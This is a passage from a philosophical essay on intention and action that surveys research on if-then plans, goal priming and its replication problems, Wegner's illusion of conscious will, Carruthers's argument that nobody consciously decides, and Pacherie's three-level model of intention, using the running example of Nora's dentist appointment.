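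The automatic response causes trouble when the plan is bad. In another experiment, people had to find the shortest way through mazes, and some planned to press a button whenever a green arrow appeared. The arrow was supposed to mark a shortcut but did so only 30 per cent of the time. People with the plan were slower to give up this strategy than people with only the goal, unless the experimenter told them outright that they were failing. Parks-Stamm and Gollwitzer suggest that people responded too quickly, and with too little thought, to reassess the plan. *More than planned* (Bieleke et al., 2018) also describes the planned response as hard to control.

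Bratman would expect these drawbacks. His imaginary robot Rosie also missed small gains by sticking to a plan, and accepted this to avoid deliberating every time. But his planner has habits that determine when she reconsiders, and an automatic response may occur before they can take effect. If Nora plans to turn into the first car park she sees, she may already be taking a ticket when she notices a free space outside the surgery.

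Such plans are not completely rigid, however. In one study, people planned not to judge football fans negatively when a picture came with a tone, and the plan affected their responses only to those pictures. According to a 2005 study by Sheeran and colleagues, if-then plans also have little effect unless the person's goal is strong and currently active, so even automatic responses seem to depend on what the person is trying to achieve.

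### Goals without a plan

Bargh proposed a more radical kind of automatic action in 1990. Psychologists already thought that a stereotype could become active in someone's mind without her awareness (Gollwitzer and Bargh 2005). If the mind represents goals in much the same way, a cue might activate a goal without her awareness, and the goal might then guide what she does. Suppose that Nora has always tried hard in examinations. Years later, the smell of an examination hall might make her try hard at a crossword, without her having decided to or noticed anything.

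*Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects* (Harris, Coburn and colleagues, 2013) describes the best-known test, which Bargh and four colleagues published in 2001. Seventy-eight people searched for words in a grid of letters. Some had lists that included words about achievement, such as "win", "compete" and "succeed", while others had neutral words such as "ranch", "carpet" and "river". Everyone then did more word searches, and those who had searched for the achievement words found more words. Bargh's group concluded that the achievement words had activated a goal of performing well. Psychologists call this procedure goal priming.

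From 2012 on, other laboratories reported that they could not repeat several well-known priming results. Harris and colleagues repeated the word-search experiment with 98 people in the final analysis. Each participant drew a folded, taped puzzle from a box, so the experimenter did not know who had the achievement words and could not unintentionally encourage them. People with the achievement words found 17.8 words on average, and people with neutral words found 19.4. The difference was not statistically significant, and it was in the opposite direction to the one predicted. The result is compatible with a small benefit from the achievement words, up to a d of about 0.15, but not with the large effects common in this literature. Bargh's group had reported a stronger effect after a five-minute delay, so Harris and colleagues added one in an experiment with 66 more people and again found no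 effect.

Other researchers disagree about how much these failures matter. *Schoolbook Texts* (2016) lists four studies as successful replications of the 2001 result. In 2021 a group led by Chen combined 23 studies of goal priming and found an average effect of d = 0.45, rising to 0.68 in field studies. In one of the field studies, a photograph of a woman winning a race led call-centre staff to raise nearly 30 per cent more money.

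In *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming*, Shanks and Vadillo (2021) give several reasons to distrust these averages. Chen's group had left out relevant studies, including a large failed replication, and had not tested for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. Small studies make this bias severe. Suppose 200 laboratories look for an effect that does not exist, each comparing two groups of 20 people. About five of them will find a statistically significant difference in the expected direction by luck. In groups this small, only a d of about 0.64 or more is significant. If journals print only those five results, the published average will be above 0.64.

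The figure of 0.68 is also suspicious because it is twice the effect of openly setting people a goal, which a separate analysis with more than 16,000 participants put at 0.34. It would be odd if a photograph that nobody mentions worked better than telling people what to aim for. Shanks and Vadillo redid the analysis of field studies with 13 results from 683 people. They found signs of publication bias and of samples too small to give reliable answers, and concluded that the evidence does not establish goal priming in the workplace. An earlier and much larger analysis of laboratory studies had also found publication bias. In related research on whether images of money change behaviour, 62 per cent of ordinary studies reported a positive result, compared with 11 per cent of studies whose researchers had registered their plans in advance.

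Schlosser, in *Dual-system theory and the role of consciousness in intentional action*, accepts that the effects may be small and hard to reproduce, but thinks it unlikely that so many studies have found nothing real. He may be right, but publication bias can also produce a large number of positive studies, so their number is weak evidence that the effects are real.

Even a reliable effect would not show that a cue can start a completely new action. Bargh's participants had consciously agreed to search for words, so if the achievement words had an effect, they changed how hard people tried at a task they were already doing. In *Automatic Actions*, Lumer says that no experiment so far has shown semantic priming starting completely new behaviour. Lumer (2019), in *Unconscious Motives and Actions*, accordingly treats priming as an influence on conscious decisions, not a replacement for them.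 Schlosser partly disagrees because he thinks this reading does not fit experiments in which priming led people to help or cooperate.

Publication bias can also inflate results about if-then plans. But the effects of these plans are often visible in ordinary behaviour, and the person has stated her goal, so nobody has to guess it.

### Did it matter that the plan was conscious?

Mele, who disputed Libet's account of when people decide, thinks research on if-then plans shows that conscious intentions are effective. He argues that people who consciously plan when and where to act do so far more often than people with the same goal who don't plan, so conscious planning affects what people do.

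In *From conscious thought to automatic action*, Martiny-Huenger et al. (2017) take up the question, raised by Libet's work, of whether conscious thoughts cause actions or merely accompany them. Their four experiments, with 363 people, varied the wording of a plan. Some participants linked an object to grabbing it, which bends the elbow, and others linked it to pointing at it, which straightens the elbow. In a later, seemingly unrelated task, the object made people faster at whichever movement their plan had implied. In the paper's words, "minor differences" in a conscious thought had systematic effects on a later automatic movement.

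These experiments vary either the content of a conscious plan alone or both its content and whether it is conscious. Orbell's planners had a plan and were aware of it, while her control group had no such plan. The opiate patients all planned consciously and differed only in what they planned, as did the people who planned to grab or to point. The experiments therefore show that plans affect action, but not that being aware of a plan contributes to its effect.

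A sceptic can therefore accept every result so far and hold that a plan's content alone guides the action. She might agree with Daniel Wegner, whose experiments suggest that the feeling of willing an action does not always match what caused it. On her view, the representation "if half past one, then coat" gets Nora out of her chair, and would do so just as well if Nora had never been aware of it.

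Bayer's second experiment suggests a way to test this. Everyone would first consciously take on the goal of classifying figures quickly. The experimenters would then show each person a sentence, either for long enough to read it or too briefly to see it:

| | Sentence they can read | Sentence too brief to see |
|---|---|---|
| If-then plan for the triangle | Conscious plan | Same content, no awareness |
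| The goal again, with no plan | Conscious goal | Unseen goal |

If a plan's content is enough to guide action, both groups that received the if-then sentence should respond faster to triangles than the groups that received only the goal. If the plan must also be conscious, only the people who read the if-then sentence should respond faster.

Neither outcome would be easy to interpret. If the unseen sentence did not speed people up, its meaning might never have registered, so the experimenters would need independent evidence that it had, such as faster recognition of the word "triangle". If it did speed them up, it might only have created an association. People who never saw the sentence did not agree to anything, and it would be strange to say that they were settled on pressing the key. To help distinguish association from commitment, another group could read and repeat the sentence as a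 memory exercise without adopting it as a plan. If this group did not speed up, thinking the words would not be enough, and the difference would lie in being committed to them.

Even without this experiment, Mele can reply that getting people to plan consciously is so far the only method that reliably gives them such plans. If no other method can, then consciousness contributes to forming plans, though perhaps to nothing afterwards. The red pill would then be a poor comparison, because a chemist can leave out the red dye without changing the drug.

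The answer also depends on what "conscious" means. Schlosser argues that a mental state affects action through its functional role, and that a conscious intention's role includes being available for reasoning and report. For a person to understand an instruction and adopt it as a plan, it normally has to be available to them in this sense. Availability is then part of how the content comes to guide action, and not an incidental feature like the colour of a pill. The sceptic's objection is much stronger against the claim that a person has to feel her intention. None of the experiments tests that claim, because none compares people who feel a plan with people who merely have it available.

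### Habits, and whether automatic acts are intentional

Nora's getting up may be intentional even if she makes no further decision to do it. Lumer tests this with the example of a mafioso who has planted a bomb under a road. An accomplice tells him that his enemy's car is coming. He can see only a narrow strip of the road, so he resolves to press the trigger the moment a car appears, and his finger moves before he has thought anything further. Pressing the trigger still seems to be his doing, even though it was automatic.

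Lumer distinguishes two kinds of cause. The sight of the car is the triggering cause, which makes the finger move now. The mafioso's earlier intention is the structuring cause, which explains why the sight of a car has that effect on him. Similarly, when someone sets an alarm clock for seven, the clock's reaching seven triggers the bell, but it rings then because she set it to. On this view, an action is intentional if an intention causes it in the right way, even if the intention doesn't come immediately before it. Nora's getting up meets this condition because her plan to go at half past one caused her to get up then.

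Habits are harder, because many of them began without a plan. Some psychologists estimate that people consciously control only about 5 per cent of what they do. Sheeran and Webb report that experience with an action at first makes people more likely to do it when they intend to, because their intentions become steadier. With still more experience the connection weakens, as familiar surroundings begin to set off the action whatever the person intends. Lumer distinguishes four ways in which such habits arise:

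- People practise something in order to make it automatic, as a pianist does with a difficult passage.
- They repeat something under a general intention, such as always to thank people who help them, and it becomes automatic although they did not aim at that.
- They repeat a larger action, such as leaving the house, until its smaller steps follow one another without thought.
- They happen to do the same thing in the same circumstances again and again, such as pushing back their hair when nervous.

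Lumer says that in the first three cases an intention covers what the person does today, so the habitual act is intentional. But a person who pushes back her hair when nervous never formed a general intention to do so. At most she had a separate intention each time, and those intentions have ended. Lumer concludes that the habitual movement is not intentional and not even an action in the strict sense, though she may still be responsible for it if she could have suppressed it.

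Schlosser reaches a different answer using Davidson's example of a cook who adds spice to a stew while thinking about something else. Schlosser thinks the cook acts intentionally, partly because he could say what he was doing and why, and partly because of how he got the habit. Schlosser calls such acts "derivatively intentional". For an act to qualify, the person must have formed the habit by doing this sort of thing with conscious intent, or have consciously endorsed the habit later. The intention must still be accessible to her, and she must still be willing to endorse it.

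On these conditions, pushing back one's hair can be intentional. If Nora used to do it deliberately to keep the hair out of her eyes, and would still give that reason, Schlosser can count today's movement as intentional, but Lumer cannot, because she never had a general policy about her hair. Anscombe's question "Why?" gives some support to each view. If Nora answers, "To keep it out of my eyes," the question applies. If she says, "I didn't know I was doing it," she refuses the question, and it is hard to see how her earlier intentions could make the movement intentional.

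Schlosser's account fits if-then plans less well. Someone who carries out a plan once, on seeing its cue, has no habit, and no conscious intention guides her at that moment if "conscious" means that she is thinking of it. Read strictly, his definition leaves out both the mafioso and Nora. He could easily extend it to cover a single intention that the person consciously formed in advance. Lumer's notion of a structuring cause already covers such an intention.

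Both accounts conflict with the common assumption that people do not control automatic processes. In *Mental Action and the Threat of Automaticity*, Wu shows how that assumption can make it seem that nobody ever acts, if action requires control, because every movement has features that nobody chooses, such as the exact path of the arm and the force of the grip. Wu's example of a pianist suggests that the assumption is mistaken. The pianist practises a passage until her left hand plays it automatically, so that she can attend to her right, and she plays the whole piece intentionally. Making part of the performance automatic gives her more control over the piece.

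Nora's drive across town is like this too. Years ago she consciously learned to brake and change gear, and on Friday she does both while thinking about her tooth. Lumer and Schlosser can each call her braking intentional because they trace it to something she once consciously intended. That explanation assumes that she once consciously formed an intention, rather than becoming aware of one that was already there.

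## Whether anyone ever consciously decides, 1999–2026

When Nora decided on Monday to see the dentist, she was conscious of something, perhaps the words "I'll go on Friday" running through her head. She assumes that this was her deciding. The American psychologist Daniel Wegner argued that such experiences are poor evidence of what causes people's actions, because the feeling of willing something is a conclusion people reach about themselves. Peter Carruthers argued that such words are not a decision, and that nobody ever decides anything consciously.

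### The feeling of willing

Imagine looking at a tree on a windless day and thinking that a certain branch is about to move. It moves. A little later you think it will move again, and it does. Wegner and Wheatley, in *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), suggest that you would start to feel you were moving the branch, and that people are in the same position with their own arms and legs. They think of what they are going to do, notice themselves doing it, and infer that the thought caused the action. On this theory the feeling of willing comes from the inference, which depends on three conditions:

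- Priority: the thought comes shortly before the action.
- Consistency: the thought matches the action.
- Exclusivity: the person sees no other likely cause.

Wegner and a colleague found that people can lose the feeling of willing an action when someone else could seem to be its cause. Students rested their fingers on "yes" and "no" keys, with another person's fingers on top of theirs, and tried to answer easy questions for that person by sensing his muscle movements. He was working for the experimenters and heard no questions. The students got 87 per cent of the answers right, but gave him 37 per cent of the credit for them.

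Priority matters more for plans. Wegner and Wheatley estimate that for a person to feel she willed an action, the thought must come before it by no more than a maximum of somewhere between 3 and 30 seconds. A plan made days earlier won't produce the feeling unless it comes back to mind just as she acts. If Nora gets up at half past one on Friday without thinking of the dentist, she may not feel that she willed it, even though her plan got her up. So, according to the theory, the lack of the feeling is not evidence that a plan had no effect.

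Wegner and Wheatley also point out that a thought can come before an action without causing it. A falling barometer comes before a storm, but low pressure causes both. Similarly, some unconscious process might produce both the thought "I'll get up" and the getting up.

### The shared mouse

Wegner and Wheatley tested whether people could feel they had willed something another person did. They sat each of 51 students opposite a confederate posing as another student. Both put their fingertips on a small board fixed to a computer mouse and together moved a cursor in slow circles over a picture of about fifty toys from the children's book *I Spy*. After about 30 seconds, the student heard ten seconds of music through headphones, during which they were to stop the cursor. The student then marked a line from "I allowed the stop to happen" (0) to "I intended to make the stop" (100).

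The student also heard a word in each trial, supposedly as a distraction. The confederate heard only instructions. On most trials he let the student stop the cursor, but on four he steered it to a particular toy, such as a swan, and stopped it there. The student heard the toy's name 30 seconds, 5 seconds or 1 second before the forced stop, or 1 second after it.

When students heard the toy's name 30 seconds before a forced stop, they rated how much they had intended the stop at about 44 on average. The average was about 60 when they heard the name 5 seconds before, similarly high at 1 second before, and lower again when they heard it after the stop. Wegner and Wheatley concluded that having the toy in mind just beforehand had made students feel they had intended a stop that someone else made.

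The effect is not large, since 16 points is about two centimetres on the 14-centimetre line. The data also have gaps, because the confederate could not always bring the cursor to the right toy. At each timing only 27 to 40 of the 51 students gave a usable rating, and only eight gave one at all four timings.

A bigger problem is that students gave the stops they were free to make themselves an average rating of 56, hardly different from the 52 they gave the forced stops. Shepherd, in *The apparent illusion of conscious deciding* (2013), takes this to show that they were confused about what anyone had decided. He expects that people who decided to stop the mouse on their own would give ratings near 100. But with two people's hands on the board, a mark near the middle may have been an honest answer.

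Rimkevičius (2021), in *Mental imagery and the illusion of conscious will*, reports the further objection that students may really have wanted to stop on the toy the confederate chose. They often said afterwards that they had been looking for the toy they heard named. Wegner and Wheatley had checked whether hearing a word drew students to the toy, and found that it did not. On free trials, students stopped 7.6 centimetres from the named toy on average, compared with 7.8 when the word named something else. But a student who was looking for the swan might still have willingly gone along when the cursor moved towards it.

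### What an illusion would prove

Even if the experiment showed that people sometimes feel they intended what someone else did, it wouldn't follow that intentions never cause actions. On Wegner and Wheatley's interpretation, the students didn't intend to make the forced stops, so no intention of theirs could have failed to cause those stops. To show that intentions do nothing, an experimenter would need people who intended to stop and did stop, but would have stopped even without the intention.

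The feeling of willing is also distinct from the intention. The feeling could be unreliable and have no effect on action even if intentions do cause actions, just as a smoke alarm can go off over burnt toast and adds nothing to the damage a fire does. Pylyshyn (2005), in *The illusion of explanation*, similarly argues that the experience itself is not an illusion, though the causal explanation people read into it may be wrong.

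Wegner and Wheatley accept that the apparent and real causes of an action probably correspond "some proportion of the time", and that the feeling of will can be a sign that the mind is causing the action. Yet they also call the belief that conscious thoughts cause actions an error, and their experiment does not show that it is one. Nahmias (2002) finds a related tension in Wegner's later book, where Wegner calls conscious will an illusion but gives it an important place in moral life. Nahmias does not think he can consistently do both.

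Rimkevičius is willing to assume that the critics are right about the older experiments, and relies on two newer ones. In a 2015 study, experimenters hypnotised people and told them to squeeze a ball in one hand or the other when a semicircle appeared on a screen. They then woke them and said that calibrating the equipment might make the participants' forearms twitch. When the semicircles appeared, people squeezed the balls, and most thought the equipment had caused the movement. Their brain activity did not differ significantly from when they later squeezed the balls knowingly. In a 2016 study, people lay in a broken brain scanner and chose a number up to one hundred. Those who believed the machine could influence their thoughts felt less in control of the choice, and some said that it had put the number into their heads.

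Rimkevičius asks why people would say such things if they had direct access to their decisions. In the first study, they may have made no new decision to notice, because the semicircle may have triggered the squeeze as the clock triggers Nora's getting up. The second study is better evidence, because people had to choose. But nothing depended on which number they picked, and they had been told to expect interference, so it is hard to say how far the result applies to a decision like Nora's.

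### Carruthers's argument

Carruthers's main argument, published in 2007, concerns deciding itself and would apply even to someone whose feelings of willing were always accurate. He thinks people learn about their own decisions much as they learn about other people's, by interpreting evidence. They have more evidence about their own, including mental images and the words they say to themselves.

Vierkant (2015), in *How Do You Know That You Settled a Question?*, explains how the argument answers an objection. Many psychologists distinguish fast, unconscious thinking from slow, conscious thinking. Perhaps people have to guess at decisions that come from the fast kind but know directly about those that come from the slow kind. Carruthers replies that slow thinking doesn't produce conscious decisions either. His argument can be set out as follows:

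1. A decision to do something settles whether to do it, so the person needs no further reasoning about that before she acts.
2. When someone seems to decide consciously, the conscious event is inner speech, such as "I will do it".
3. Inner speech leads to action only through further unconscious events. Some process has to interpret the words as a decision, so that the person comes to believe she has decided, and this belief has to combine with a desire to do what she has decided.
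4. These further events are a continuation of her reasoning about whether to act.
5. So the inner speech does not settle whether to act. (From 3 and 4.)
6. So the inner speech is not the decision. (From 1 and 5.)
7. So nobody ever consciously decides. (From 2 and 6.)

Planning theorists can't easily reject line 1, because it is their own view of what a decision does. For Bratman, Nora's decision on Monday ends her deliberation about whether to go.

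But in a version of line 1 that Shepherd quotes, Carruthers says a decision should lead to movement "without the intervention of any further practical reasoning". Taken literally, that would rule out almost every decision about the future. After Monday, Nora still has to reason about whether to drive and who will cover for her. A planning theorist can accept only that she needs no more reasoning about *whether* to go.

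This makes line 4 harder to defend. Suppose a manager leaves her assistant the note "Book the Paris flight". The assistant has to read it, see that it isn't a joke, and be willing to do as the manager asks, but none of this reopens the question of whether to go to Paris. If the assistant instead considers whether the trip is worth the money, and sometimes doesn't book it, the note has not settled the question. Carruthers needs the unconscious processes to resemble the second case, but interpreting one's own words as a decision sounds more like the first. Vierkant says that even if we knew exactly which processes occur, we would still have to ask whether they count as deliberation.

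### People who misexplain themselves

Carruthers supports line 3 partly with evidence that people confabulate, meaning they sincerely give false explanations of what they do. In a 1977 study, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to judge which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best quality. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when asked to explain their choice.

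Shepherd replies that people who are wrong about why they decided can still be right that they decided. He imagines Dan, who has two children and one ice cream sandwich left. Dan resolves to give it to whichever child deserves it more, then pictures his daughter's delight and gives it to her. If he later says she deserved it, he is confabulating, unaware that he favours her. But he may still have been fully aware of deciding to give it to her. The case resembles Anscombe's man at the pump, who knows what he is doing under some descriptions but not others.

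Carruthers also cites a 1992 experiment by Joaquim Brasil-Neto and colleagues, who asked people to choose which index finger to move when they heard the click of a device that can stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse. When the device stimulated the motor area on one side of the brain, people who moved within 200 milliseconds chose the finger on the opposite side of the body 80 per cent of the time. They were unaware of any influence on their choice. Carruthers concluded that the pulse had moved their fingers and that they had only imagined deciding.

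Shepherd points out that the pulse had no such effect on people who took longer than 200 milliseconds, and that it did not fully determine even the fast choices. The researchers also did not say exactly what people reported. He offers another explanation, based on a 2012 study in which people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. The closer they came to a decision, the more strongly their arms reacted to a push, so the brain's movement system seems to follow a decision as it develops. The people who moved quickly in the 1992 experiment may already have been about to choose that finger, and the pulse may have been just enough to make them choose it. Shepherd has no direct evidence that this happened, but his explanation fits the results at least as well as Carruthers's does.

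In *Free will without consciousness?* (2022), Mudrik, Gur Arie and colleagues review a growing body of research on unconscious influences on decisions, and acknowledge that the research methods have limits. A person can be influenced unconsciously and still decide consciously. Nora may choose one dentist over another partly because she saw his name on a bus she doesn't remember, and still be aware of choosing him. Vierkant nevertheless thinks such findings challenge anyone who defends the view that people consciously decide. If the unconscious influences seem enough to explain the action, the defender has to say what the conscious event added.

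### Assent and commitment

Mele rejects line 2. On his account, which Shepherd summarises, deciding is forming an intention by assenting to a plan of action. Assenting is a momentary mental act, distinct from the deliberation before it and not reducible to saying "I will do it" to oneself. The intention arises in the act of assenting, not after it. Someone decides consciously if she is aware of assenting throughout the act.

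Mele also rejects line 3. He thinks it is clear that a conscious intention sometimes leads straight to movement, without any extra belief that one has decided or desire to act on the intention. Vierkant notes that Mele doesn't explain why this is clear. Carruthers could grant that someone with an intention needs no additional desire to carry it out, and still say that the intention forms only after unconscious processes have interpreted the words. To settle the matter, we would need to know whether people are ever aware of assenting itself, as opposed to words or images that accompany it.

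Keith Frankish, a philosopher who distinguishes two levels of thinking, accepts much of line 3 but not the conclusion. He thinks a conscious decision about the future is a commitment, which has its effects because the person believes she has made it and wants to keep to it. When Nora tells herself on Monday that she will go, she adopts a policy of treating the question as closed. Frankish says such inner speech can be a genuine decision because it ends conscious reasoning on the topic. Unconscious processes then help carry out the policy, but that doesn't mean they made the decision.

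Shepherd uses Frankish's account against Carruthers. Frankish introduced the belief that one has decided, and the desire to act on that decision, to explain how people keep long-term commitments. Someone who decides to leave work this minute has no long-term commitment to keep, so Shepherd sees no reason to think she needs that belief and desire. This reply helps with decisions to act now but is less useful to a planning theorist, who is mainly interested in decisions about the future. For Nora's Monday decision to be conscious, Frankish probably has to be right, and keeping a commitment must not count as making the decision again.

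Shepherd also considers what would follow if Carruthers were right about the mind. Suppose you think about getting off the couch in five seconds and say to yourself "sounds good". Unconscious processes then have to interpret this before you form an intention, which you do 90 per cent of the time. Shepherd suggests that we might then revise our concept of deciding, so that people decide consciously if they are aware of an assent that reliably starts this process, even if they are unaware of when the intention formed. The revised concept would no longer apply if the unconscious processes regularly overrode the assent.

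He says explicitly that none of this proves that people ever decide consciously. He claims only that Carruthers has not shown that they don't.

### Two ways of settling a question

Vierkant noticed that philosophers on opposite sides of the debate about self-knowledge use the idea of settling a question. Richard Moran uses it to explain why people know their own minds in a special way. If someone asks whether you believe the sun ever shines in Scotland, you don't search your mind for a belief. You think about the weather there, and by settling that question you also find out what you believe. Nora can find out whether she intends to see the dentist by considering whether to go, without observing herself. Carruthers starts from the same idea but concludes that people do have to observe themselves, because nothing conscious settles the question.

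According to Vierkant, they mean different things by "settling the question." In one sense, Nora settles the question if she would sincerely answer "yes" when asked whether she is going. Pamela Hieronymi, whose views are close to Moran's, treats the link between intending something and giving such an answer as part of the concept of intention. In the other sense, which is the one Carruthers means, Nora settles the question only if she is set to go, so that she will act when the time comes unless something intervenes.

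The first sense can't be a complete account of intention. If a sincere "yes" were by definition enough for having an intention, people could never be wrong about their intentions, and nobody would need experiments to find out whether an intention can be unconscious. People could also have intentions that gave them no tendency to act, even though that tendency is part of what distinguishes intentions from other attitudes.

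Vierkant thinks both senses belong to our concept of intention, and describes two ways to combine them. We could say that anyone who consciously takes the question of what to do as settled has an intention, and accept that a few intentions don't control action. He compares these intentions to the beliefs of patients who say that an impostor has replaced their partner but do not call the police. Some philosophers count this as a belief even though it affects behaviour less than most beliefs do. Alternatively, we could say that a person has an intention only when they are set to act. Consciously settling the question would then make an intention very likely but not certain, and people would have to find out by observation whether they had one.

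He does not choose between them, but the planning theory fits the second option much better, since it defines intentions partly by their control over conduct. The second option also makes sense of Anna, the politician's wife who sincerely decided to end her affair but would never try to, because she settled the question only in the first sense.

### Telling oneself to get up

Vierkant gives the example of a person who tells herself in the morning to "get up now" and then finds that she has turned over to doze for another five minutes. He takes this to suggest that inner speech that sounds like a decision sometimes isn't one, because the matter wasn't settled. Carruthers would expect this, since on his view her words needed unconscious support, which they lacked on this occasion.

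The case has other explanations, though. "Get up now" is an order, and people can give themselves orders without accepting them, so Mele can say she never assented to it. Or she may have assented and then given in to the warmth of the bed. Vierkant himself says an intention doesn't always lead to action, since otherwise nobody could be weak-willed or change their mind.

Bratman's two sides of commitment suggest how to tell these explanations apart. If she had already put one foot on the floor, or had started working out whether there was time for a shower before her train, she was probably settled on getting up, if only briefly. If neither her movements nor her reasoning changed, she was probably still undecided despite the words. The explanation may well differ from one morning to another.

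The mornings when she does get up matter more to the argument, because Carruthers has to say that unconscious interpretation came between her words and her movement then too. Suppose she gets up promptly on 90 of the 100 mornings when she tells herself to, but on only 30 of the 100 when she doesn't. Talking to herself would then seem to help, unless she does it mainly when she is nearly ready to get up anyway. Such figures could show that her words meet Shepherd's revised standard for a conscious decision. But we would expect the same figures whether her words led straight to an intention or had to be interpreted first, so they could not show whether Mele or Carruthers is right.

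### What Carruthers has said since

Carruthers later extended his conclusion to thought in general. In *The Illusion of Conscious Thought* (2017), he argues that judgments and decisions are not conscious on either of two common views of consciousness. On one view, a mental state is conscious if it is widely accessible to other processes in the mind. On the other, it is conscious if the person is aware of it without interpreting herself.

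In the 2019 interview *There Is No Such Thing as Conscious Thought*, Carruthers told Ayan that inner speech and images are conscious, but that people know their own decisions only through interpretation. The interpretation is so quick that they don't notice it, which gives them an "illusion of immediacy". He suggested that the illusion is useful. When someone says "I want to help you", it is hard enough to work out whether she is sincere, and it saves effort to assume that she at least knows her own mind.

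Rimkevičius adapts the view to cases where people have no behaviour to interpret, as when someone decides to raise her arm but hears a signal to stop before she moves it. He proposes that she instead interprets a mental image of the movement, or words she said to herself.

In his recent work on the will, Carruthers nonetheless accepts two claims from Bratman's planning theory, that intentions are states of their own and that they resist reconsideration, and he tries to explain how they resist it. On his account, an active intention directs attention to what is relevant and suppresses competing plans. Noticing that an alternative would interfere with an existing goal feels slightly bad, which discourages the person from considering it. When someone recalls an intention, valuing steadfastness can also give her a fresh desire to carry it out.

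That last point weakens his earlier argument. In 2007 he took the need for a desire to do what one has decided as a sign that the conscious words were not yet a decision. But if someone who already has an intention can also draw on a desire to stick to it, Nora may already have decided when she spoke on Monday, even if such a desire helped get her up on Friday.

Carruthers also told Ayan that conscious reflection affects what people do. His view therefore allows that Nora's conscious thoughts on Monday helped to produce her intention, even if she was not conscious of it forming. On Tuesday she can still tell her colleague that she is busy on Friday. Carruthers would say that she knows this by interpretation, so her plan is not conscious by his standard. But the plan is still available to her, because availability requires only that she can report it and reason from it.

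## From plans to movements, 2008–2026

Whether or not Nora decided consciously on Monday, her plan has to produce particular movements on Friday. The plan specifies a dentist and a time but not how far to open her hand for her car keys, and the processes that open her hand have no information about dentists. Pacherie (2008), in *The phenomenology of action*, proposed a model that connects plans to movements by dividing intention into three levels.

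Earlier theories mostly had two levels of intention. In 1983 the philosopher John Searle distinguished a "prior intention", which comes before the action, from an "intention in action", which causes and guides the movement. Pacherie's *The content of intentions* (2000) pointed out that anyone who draws this distinction has to explain how the two are connected. Her 2008 model adds a third level for the fine detail of movement. It also rejects the assumption that a plan has no further role once the movement starts.

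### Three levels of intention

On Friday, Nora's intentions would look roughly like this:

| | Distal intention | Proximal intention | Motor intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | See the dentist at two, going by car | Pick up those keys now | A reach and grip that suit the keys |
| Content | A description in concepts, with many details open | The plan, tied to what she perceives | Movements, in a form the motor system can use |
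| Time scale | From as much as years before the action until it ends | The pace of perception and thought | Fractions of a second |
| What it monitors | The overall goal, side effects, and fit with her other plans and values | The immediate goal and the situation as she sees it | Differences between expected and actual sensations |
| Awareness | She can report it and her reasons for it | She can easily become aware of it | She has little or no access to the details |

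To act on the description, Nora has to connect it with something in front of her. Pacherie (2006), in *Towards a dynamic theory of intentions*, gives the example of someone who intends to get rid of an armchair she inherited from her uncle. Nobody can see that a chair came from an uncle, so she has to judge that it is the red one next to the fireplace. Nora similarly has to recognise the keys on her desk as the keys to her car.

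The step from a proximal to a motor intention requires no such judgement, and some of the intention's content can be lost. In an early version of the stopping experiment, people had to follow a green target with their finger if it jumped, but stop if it changed colour. When it did both, their fingers sometimes followed it. Pacherie's explanation is that the motor system uses the target's position but not its colour, so the intention to point at the green target became a motor intention to point at a place, without the condition about colour.

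A motor intention represents the position of the keys in terms of the movements needed to reach them, and their shape in terms of possible grips. It also depends on what the person will do next. People grasp a cup differently when they plan to drink from it than when they plan to turn it upside down.

All three levels then operate together. While Nora drives, her distal intention helps her keep track of which steps remain and limits what she will do to complete them. If she could arrive by two only by speeding past a school, she would accept being late. In *Intentions*, their revision of the model, Mylopoulos and Pacherie (2019) contrast this with Bratman's view. As they read him, a present-directed intention replaces the future-directed one when the time comes to act.

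The distal intention also explains why people can say so much about what they are doing. In Kevin Falvey's example, a man sitting on his couch with a newspaper can truthfully say that he is making bread, because he is waiting for the dough to rise. He couldn't learn this from anything he is doing or looking at in that moment.

Some actions begin without a plan. A heavy smoker absorbed in an argument may take a cigarette and light it without noticing. On Pacherie's account, the sight of the packet triggers a motor intention directly. If he notices halfway through and decides to carry on, a proximal intention then also controls an action it did not start.

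### When something goes wrong

Control returns to a higher level when a lower one cannot solve a problem. If Nora's hand starts slightly to one side of the keys, the motor level corrects it without her noticing. If the key ring catches on a drawer handle, she has to look down and free it, which takes a proximal intention. If the car then won't start however she turns the key, she has to revise her distal plan and find a taxi.

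Later work on the tilted-line task supports the lower part of this account. People corrected small tilts without noticing them, but when the tilt passed about 14 degrees on average, they realised something was wrong and began to correct it deliberately. Jeannerod's group thought people had noticed a mismatch between where they saw the line and where they felt their hand, but Pacherie thinks it more likely that they noticed the line wasn't where they expected to see it.

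She relies partly on an experiment that Marcel published in 2003. He vibrated a tendon at the elbow, which made people feel that their unseen arm was in a different place. On some trials they had to move the arm left to reach a light, but it felt as if they would have to move it right. When he asked them to draw the movement beforehand, they drew it to the right. They then moved correctly to the left, and afterwards 60 to 70 per cent still drew a movement to the right. Since most people missed such a large difference between the movement they had planned and the one they could feel, the people drawing lines probably missed a much smaller one. Marcel's participants also carried out their plan to reach the light while being wrong about how they were doing it.

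### Why the levels should agree

Pacherie hoped the motor level would also help explain how an intention must cause a movement for the movement to be an action, a problem Davidson had given up on. Suppose John intends to kneel and propose marriage, but when he reaches his beloved, he is so overcome that his legs give way and he sinks to his knees. His intention has caused the movement he intended, but he has not performed the action of kneeling. Mylopoulos and Pacherie suggest that the causal chain lacks a motor intention. That seems right about John, but in another case a surge of emotion might also cause a motor intention to kneel. We would then have to ask whether his plan had caused the motor intention in the right way.

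The link between plans and motor representations is puzzling even when nothing goes wrong. Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2014), in *Intention and Motor Representation in Purposive Action*, call this the interface problem. They start from the difference between content and format. A line on a map and a list of written directions can represent the same route in different formats, and each format is easier to use for some purposes. Reversing the route is easier with the map, for instance, while listing the landmarks is easier with the written directions.

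Butterfill and Sinigaglia argue that intentions must have a sentence-like format because people reason with them. Someone can intend to cross seven different bridges in 48 hours before choosing which ones. The evidence that motor representations have another format comes largely from studies of imagination. Imagining an action from the inside takes about as long as performing it, and it takes more effort if the action would be awkward. When people judge whether a picture shows a left or a right hand, they make more mistakes if the hand's position would be uncomfortable to adopt. Similar judgements about rotated letters show no such effect. This difference between hands and letters does not appear in people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that impairs motor representation. They see the same pictures and answer the same questions as healthy people, so the result is unlikely to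 be due to a difference in what the two groups represent.

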